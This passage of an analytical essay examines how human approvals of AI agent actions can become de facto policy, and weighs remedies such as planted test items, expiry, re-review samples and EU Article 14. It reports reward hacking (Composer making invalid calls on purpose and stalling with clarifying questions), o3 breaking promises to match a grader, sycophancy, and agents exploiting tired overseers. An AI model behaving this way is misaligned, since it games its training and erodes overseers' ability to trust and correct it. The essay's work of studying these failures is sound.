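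Retraining on the visible outcomes can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, restated here as a lending problem. Everyone who applies would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of type A and one in ten is of type B. The bank's model has a single setting, ranging from zero to some maximum, for how strongly it favours type B. With full information, the best setting is zero, and the bank lends to everyone. A model that starts with even a slight preference for type B lends only to type B, and because those borrowers all repay, the data appear to confirm the preference. Retraining then moves the setting to its maximum, the furthest point from the best setting.

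Reviewers who wrongly refuse uploads to a certain firm could get stuck in the same way. Wrong releases are harder to notice than bad loans, because a bank soon sees a missed repayment, while a company may never learn who read its logs. The next table combines earlier figures to illustrate a case with 1,000 held uploads, 30 of them harmful, and reviewers who refuse 3% of the harmless uploads and 13.6% of the harmful ones.

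| | Released | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | 941 | 29 |
| **Harmful** | 26 | 4 |

If the company notices one harm in ten, it will correct about three of the 26 wrong releases. A model trained on the record would then learn from 23 harmful uploads marked as acceptable. The 29 wrong refusals have no outcome that could correct them, because the uploads never happened, although some users may complain and get them reversed. These 29 make up most of the 33 refusals in the record, so the model would learn little about danger from the refusals either.

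Researchers have proposed several partial remedies. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between reviewers as a source of information, since a lenient reviewer may have released the kind of case that a strict one refuses. By the paper's own account, however, some of the assumptions needed to work out a model's true error rate are too strong.

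Another approach is to use experts' agreement in place of the missing outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested such a method in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are known only for the reports that staff decide to pursue. The method performed best in every case except the one the paper identifies as its failure mode. Any method that relies on agreement is vulnerable to mistakes that the experts share, such as overlooking the names below the edge of the prompt.

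Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume the worst about refused cases, within limits set by what the decision-maker already knows. In lending experiments, this worked nearly as well as training with every outcome visible. But their method assumes that the outcomes of accepted cases are known, which is reasonable for loans but not for leaked logs.

### An argument in four premises

The worry about automated reviewers can be set out as an argument:

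1. Developers take approvals as evidence that the approved actions were acceptable.
2. When reviewers are overloaded, their approvals are poor evidence of this.
3. A model that learns from the approvals applies their standard to far more actions than the reviewers ever saw.
4. As automation spreads, people do fewer of the reviews that would expose the model's errors.

If all four are true, a habit of careless clicking can become a de facto policy that software enforces with perfect consistency.

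Cursor's rewards and Auto-review's usability score both treat acceptance as a good sign. But Anthropic has said publicly that many users approve by reflex, which gives it a strong reason not to train a safety classifier on their approvals. OpenAI similarly complains that tired reviewers approve commands they don't understand. Public documents don't establish what else companies do with approval data. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions used accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis, but Anthropic doesn't say there whether any training includes answers to permission prompts. The idea that approvals become unwritten policy probably applies best to a company with a large log of approvals and no written policy.

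**Approvals under load.** The planted-command experiment supports this premise well, but a developer could reply that only careful decisions need to go into the training data. That reply depends on whether some reviewers are consistently careful, which the experiment did not establish. If some are, the developer could find them with planted test items and train only on their decisions. If not, the developer would have to pick out the times when reviewers were careful.

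Training data limited to carefully considered decisions would also be biased. Developers say they look harder at requests to delete files or gain higher privileges, so the data would contain many alarming requests and few that look routine. An automated reviewer trained on it might become good at judging deletions but remain poor at judging log uploads.

Automated review has spread. By April 2026, most of the Codex desktop app's use inside OpenAI, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process), was in Auto-review mode. A flaw in a shared reviewer can affect more projects than one developer's bad habit because it reaches everyone who relies on the reviewer, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

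The main objection is that automated reviewers can be better than people, as auto mode was at catching the planted commands. Fixing a shared reviewer also improves it for everyone who uses it. When the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

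This evidence counters the claim that automated review must inherit human carelessness. It doesn't show that a reviewer that learned from raw approvals would avoid that carelessness, because auto mode follows written rules and Apollo's cases came from people who knew the cases were attacks.

Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than without it. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review refused seven, and Codex found another way forward after four of those refusals. People therefore saw only the other three requests. If Auto-review had wrongly approved an action, no one would have been asked to review it.

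This premise is in tension with the one about overloaded reviewers. If human approvals are as poor as Anthropic's experiment suggests, removing them loses very little. The argument is stronger if the fourth premise is about careful reviews, which do expose errors and which companies may stop paying for once automation seems to work. Automation doesn't force them to stop, though, and they could use the hours it saves to check a small sample thoroughly.

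The argument therefore applies most strongly to a reviewer that a company trained on raw approvals or tuned to match them. It mostly doesn't apply to Auto mode or Auto-review, though `/auto-mode-setup` is a partial exception.

### From tired approvals to persuasive agents

Approvals might also change how the agent behaves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a feedback loop with roughly these steps:

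1. Long use of agents leaves overseers tired and detached from the work.
2. They approve quickly, and accept explanations that read fluently.
3. Developers treat the approvals as evidence of success and train on them.
4. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
5. Overseers find it harder still to review the work properly.

This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval no longer reflects careful scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage; here, the model does so by exploiting a reviewer's tiredness.

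This position paper argues from existing research, runs no training experiment, and calls the loop "potential". The first two steps have fair evidence, including the planted-command experiment. The third step is the weakest, and Mitchell and colleagues support it by noting that developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by measures such as how often users disapprove. But evaluating an agent is not the same as training it, and a paid rater who compares two chat answers is doing a different job from a user who releases a command.

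They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and conclude that people are becoming a less reliable corrective. But this trend also weakens the feedback loop they describe, since approvals from tired reviewers can't distort training that doesn't use those approvals.

Composer is the nearest deployed case, and it did learn to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Since a discarded example could never earn a bad score, Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. This was one-sided feedback again, except that the agent itself caused the feedback to be missing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

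Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. That seems right for code that visibly fails, but it is much less reassuring about harm that users don't notice, and neither trick depended on persuading anyone.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. This is a more basic part of the loop. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task,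 while company leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were swapped. The conflict matters because without it, a model might follow the grader only as a clue to what its developers want.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
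|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the main change was that its rate fell to 9% once it believed honesty would be rewarded. On 14 other coding tests about harmless style choices, such as quotation marks, the models also matched the grader's preferences more often as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

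The experiment makes the fourth step of the loop more plausible. If a model like the late version came to believe that its reviewers reward smooth summaries, it might well write them whether or not they were accurate. But the experiment used an automated grader instead of tired human reviewers, and the model's beliefs came from documents, not from experience with reviewers.

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, concerns human preferences more directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training on imperfect human preferences can increase sycophancy. This happens when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring answers before that training begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that preferences are the main source. It tracked sycophancy through every saved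 version of models with fully open training, and traced most of it to pre-training on general text and fine-tuning on example answers that developers select, both of which come before training on preferences.

The two papers can be reconciled if the earlier stages create the tendency and preference training sometimes strengthens it. Agents could become persuasive in a similar way. In that case, a company that removed every careless approval from its training data might still have an agent that writes overconfident summaries, and would also need to check its fine-tuning examples. To look for the loop in practice, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

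## Trials of measures that keep approvals from becoming policy

Tracking an agent's style against its user's fatigue is one of more than twenty remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose. They sort them into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question about what the approval assumes |
| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone; one review for a whole batch of changes; automatic checks of anything that needs no judgement |
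| Behavioural monitoring | Review times, rates of disagreement, planted errors, audits of old decisions |
| Training | Regular work without AI; practice at telling fluent answers from correct ones |
| Workload | Compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers who know the work, don't benefit from the approval and have no output targets |

The list of remedies draws on research in other fields, and Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of any of them on people who approve agent actions. Most of the remedies aim to improve the decision to release a held action. Few would stop a bad release from becoming a precedent, so an organisation also needs measures that limit the reuse and spread of past approvals.

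### Fewer decisions, made with more care

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single prompts, which suggests that people give larger decisions more thought. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. A reviewer can then see that one step copied customer records into a file and the next step attached that file to an email.

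No published trial seems to have measured whether people stop more harmful actions when they review plans or batches. Batch review suits edits that someone can undo, but it comes too late for an upload. People can review a plan before the agent acts, but the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. Approving plans would be safer if software held every action that the plan didn't mention.

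Another proposal is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. For `billing.log`, the reviewer would read the task, open the file and write down who may receive it before the prompt showed the destination the agent had chosen. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier work on this technique but give no figures, and nobody appears to have tried it on held agent actions. The technique would add time to every request, so it probably makes sense only for risky ones. Users may also resist it, since there is early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their overreliance.

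In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, participants sometimes approved the kind of action they had earlier said an assistant should never take, so recording a view may not be enough. A prompt showing the earlier answer might prevent some of these contradictions, but that is also untested.

### Planted test items

The best evidence on planted test items comes from airports. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted the item. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the fake; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The system records every hit and miss.

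In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one airport faced over four years. The system planted an item in 2.9% of the bag images. They compared the results with those of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted items had almost 50% higher odds of catching the item in a covert test.

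Scores on planted items therefore reflect screeners' ability to detect real threats, but overstate it. Screeners found a larger share of the planted items than of the real ones, so someone who finds 90% of planted items would probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

The scores also need a lot of data. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

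*r*′ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, 93 planted items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Reaching 0.9 would take about 3.9 times as many, or roughly 360. If a reviewer of agent actions answers 100 requests a day and the company plants items at the airport's rate, the reviewer would see about three a day and need 32 working days to reach 0.7 and about half a year to reach 0.9. A developer who answers ten prompts a day would need more than a year to reach 0.7. Individual scores are therefore practical only in a busy queue, but a team can pool its results and learn much sooner how the whole queue performs.

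Planting items might also improve detection, because reviewers would see harmful requests more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted images with the double reading that an Australian breast screening service uses, in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. In the protocol with planted images, only one person read each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

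The participants, mostly students, searched for letters in one experiment and simulated tumours in another. They probably found more targets in both when planted images were included. But in the tumour experiment, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants became more willing to report a target without getting better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

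Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer real problems may make more sense in a review queue than in cancer screening, because a wrongly refused upload usually causes a delay, while a false alarm in screening sends a healthy person for more tests. But if reviewers refused a fifth of harmless requests, many users would turn the prompts off.

The kind of action a company plants also matters. Chen and Howe describe earlier experiments in which people found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently, but did not find a rare gun more often when water bottles appeared frequently. Planted deletions might similarly do little to help reviewers notice a bad upload. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a related technique, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Unlike slower responses or working in pairs, the bursts helped people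 find rare targets, but they also raised false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, the effect fades within a few dozen trials.

Reviewers may also recognise the fake requests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, because the item looked badly placed or because no terrorist would hide it there. The figure was 65% when the system put the item among loose belongings in a tray and 8% when it put it in a bag. A command to delete a production database would look just as odd during work on a web page's colours. Companies could make the fake requests more realistic by adapting real ones later found to be harmful.

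### Ending an approval

An expiry date limits how long a release can be used to decide later cases. Session approvals in OpenAI's Codex end with the session, and most of Meta's cross-check protections expire after a year. Neither company appears to have published evidence that expiry reduced the number of wrong exceptions. Expiry would at least have many old exceptions to end, since most of the exclusions in Sigma's security rules were still in force after three years.

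The drawback of having rules expire is that developers must renew them. If a developer has 45 rules and each lasts 90 days, one expires every two days on average. That is a small burden, but a monthly list with a "renew all" button would encourage developers to approve by reflex, which is how many of the rules were created. It would be better to let each rule lapse silently and ask the developer again when the agent next proposes a matching action. The developer would then have a real case to look at, and unused rules would disappear without a prompt.

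A fixed expiry date is also arbitrary, because a rule may become unsafe the day after someone writes it if the developer switches to an untested model or the log format changes to include names. A rule could expire on events like these as well as on a date, if the software can detect them.

Revocation lets people withdraw an approval as soon as they regret it, but few of the proposed systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly allow it. They cite Zhang and Wang's study of 18 web agents, which found cases where the way to revoke access was missing or deceptive, and cases where the permission that took effect was broader than the one the user had selected.

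A "revoke" button is of little use to someone who doesn't know which approval to cancel. If the log recorded the rule that allowed each action, a user who found one bad upload could cancel that rule and list everything else it had allowed. No one seems to have tested whether people would use such a feature. Revoking an approval also can't recall a file that has already been uploaded, or remove the approval's influence from a model already trained on it.

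Claude Code's auto mode suspends broad rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which is milder because the rules return when the user leaves that mode. Narrower rules still apply before a command reaches the classifier, so a hasty rule about one upload site could remain in effect. Anthropic says that Claude Code falls back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, but doesn't say whether this restores the broad rules. If it does, they return right after the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions.

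No trial isolates the effect of suspending rules. The experiment with planted commands compared auto mode's classifier with human approval and did not vary the rules. One drawback of suspending rules is that it can lead to denials. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included at least one denial. Suspended rules led to denials in at most that share of sessions, because the classifier also blocks commands that no rule ever covered.

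### Reviewing a sample of past releases

Expiry and revocation don't help much with a practice that has spread by word of mouth, because there may be no stored rule to cancel. A company can still have a second person check a random sample of past releases.

Suppose 5% of releases are wrong, and the company wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A perfect second reviewer will find none in a sample of *n* with probability 0.95ⁿ. The company needs this to be at most 5%:

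*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

so it should check 59 releases. The number hardly depends on how many releases there are, provided the sample is a small part of the total.

A real second reviewer will miss some mistakes. If they catch a share *c* of the wrong releases, each release in the sample has a probability of only 0.05 × *c* of revealing a mistake, and

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.05*c*)

| Second reviewer | Share of wrong releases caught (*c*) | Sample needed |
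|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 59 |
| As good as auto mode was on commands that testers had approved | 88% | 67 |
| Catches half | 50% | 119 |
| As good as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 440 |

If each check takes five minutes, 59 checks take about five hours and 440 take about 37. If a company's reviewers are inattentive, adding more reviewers like them uses a lot of staff time to find mistakes.

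The share *c* also needs care, because a reviewer has already missed every wrong release in the sample. In the earlier case, each reviewer misses 20% of harmful uploads, and half of those misses are files with customers' names below the part the prompt displays. A second reviewer with the same prompt catches 80% of harmful uploads in general, but only about 44% of those the first reviewer released. The sample has to grow from 74 to 134, and even then the second reviewer can't find any of the files with hidden names. Chen and Howe note a similar problem in visual search, where a second searcher tends to miss the same targets as the first. The second reviewer should therefore open the file, not just read the prompt.

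A second reviewer can also raise false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 3% of good releases, there is an 83% chance of at least one objection even when all 59 releases in the sample are good. Someone has to settle each objection by looking at the evidence before the company concludes that its reviewers are making mistakes.

If a perfect reviewer finds no mistakes in a sample of 59 releases, that is good evidence that fewer than 5% of all releases are wrong, but a 4% error rate across 10,000 releases would still mean 400 mistakes. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 held uploads, 26 of the 967 releases (2.7%) were wrong, and the reviewer would need to check a little over 100 releases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

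Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a sample of approved agent actions was reviewed again. The nearest evidence is from the hospital where pharmacists checked some of the overridden drug alerts.

### Reasons, reuse counts and owners

If reviewers recorded why they released an action, later reviewers could see how far that approval extends, which could limit its spread. Past cases did make people more consistent in the Case Law Grounding experiment. In practice, though, recorded reasons are often poor. The hospital prescribers picked a default from a menu, and the security analysts couldn't explain most of their correct decisions.

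Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking at high-stakes moments what assumption an approval rests on. This might get a more useful answer than a less specific question would. If the answer for `billing.log` is "the file contains only error codes", the next reviewer can check that. This is still a proposal, and people in a hurry could easily paste in the same answer every time.

Companies could also start by reviewing the approvals that have allowed the most later actions. Suppose one of 500 saved approvals is bad and accounts for 40% of all the actions that ran without a prompt. A random sample of 59 approvals has only a 12% chance of including it. A random sample of 59 actions will almost certainly include several that it allowed, because sampling actions gives more weight to heavily reused approvals. Sorting approvals by use would find this one at once. The main objection is that a rarely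 used approval may allow something much worse, such as sending out passwords, so companies should also consider severity. This kind of prioritising seems to be untested in agent queues.

When a review finds an unwritten practice, such as "we release all logs to the library's maker", the company could name an owner to decide what to do about it. The owner would receive a description of the practice, a sample of cases and a deadline, and would then adopt the practice, narrow it or cancel it. If the owner did nothing by the deadline, reviewers would go back to the written rule and the related saved approvals would lapse.

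Hospital committees that retire alerts do something similar, but there is no known trial of the arrangement for agents. It could fail because the owner also has a queue and may approve everything in it. That could be worse than leaving a practice unofficial, because later reviewers would have good reason to trust a practice the owner had approved. The company could test owners as it tests reviewers, by including an unacceptable practice among the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues' advice to separate roles also applies here, since a project manager who benefits from quick uploads is a poor choice of owner.

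### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, which supplies the system, must build in suitable measures where feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

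- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much or automatically, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 14 requires an independent second review only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

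These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. The amended *Article 113* applies that date to the part of the Act containing Article 14. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope.

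Even then, many review queues will fall outside Article 14. A coding agent that uploads error logs would not normally count as high-risk, while an agent that ranks job applicants could.

The duty concerning automation bias is also rather weak. It requires that overseers can remain aware of the tendency, but people who know about it may still approve one request after another. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the duty will be to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a staffed queue, for example, the provider can write a warning, but the deployer decides how many requests a reviewer has waiting.

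Article 14 doesn't mention stored approvals or precedents either. A regulator might argue that oversight is not effective if an old release determines the outcome of new cases without anyone noticing, but the article doesn't state this explicitly.

### Surveillance, and learning to pass the test

Planted items, review times and disagreement rates all produce data about employees. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Airports already use scores on planted items this way. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, and Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise people for their scores.

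Another reason for caution, besides the objection to being watched, is that scores based on few planted items are unreliable. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences. In the last half-year of their data, reaching that level took 324 planted items per screener, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. If reviewers of agent actions varied as much as the screeners did in the first half-year, a score based on a dozen planted commands would have a reliability of about 0.23, meaning that more than three quarters of the variation in scores would be due to chance.

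A company can avoid much of this by pooling the results and discarding the names. It could also use a missed item only to trigger a break or a change of task, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. But it then can't identify the most careful reviewers and send them the riskiest requests.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people have a reason to score well on it. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score on planted items rose over the four years and passed 90%. The screeners may have improved through training and experience or learned to recognize the images, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, with every item shown from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

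Planted items are harder to satisfy than other measures, which reviewers can meet by waiting ten seconds before clicking or by refusing an occasional harmless request to look independent. With planted items, reviewers have to refuse the right requests. But a reviewer who refuses everything also gets a perfect score, so the company must also count wrongly refused requests.

Airports check planted-item scores against covert tests with real objects. A company could do the same by having outside testers get an agent to propose harmful uploads of dummy data, and counting how often the uploads get through the whole queue. If scores on planted items rise for a year while reviewers catch no more of the covert attempts, the reviewers have probably learned to recognise the planted items.
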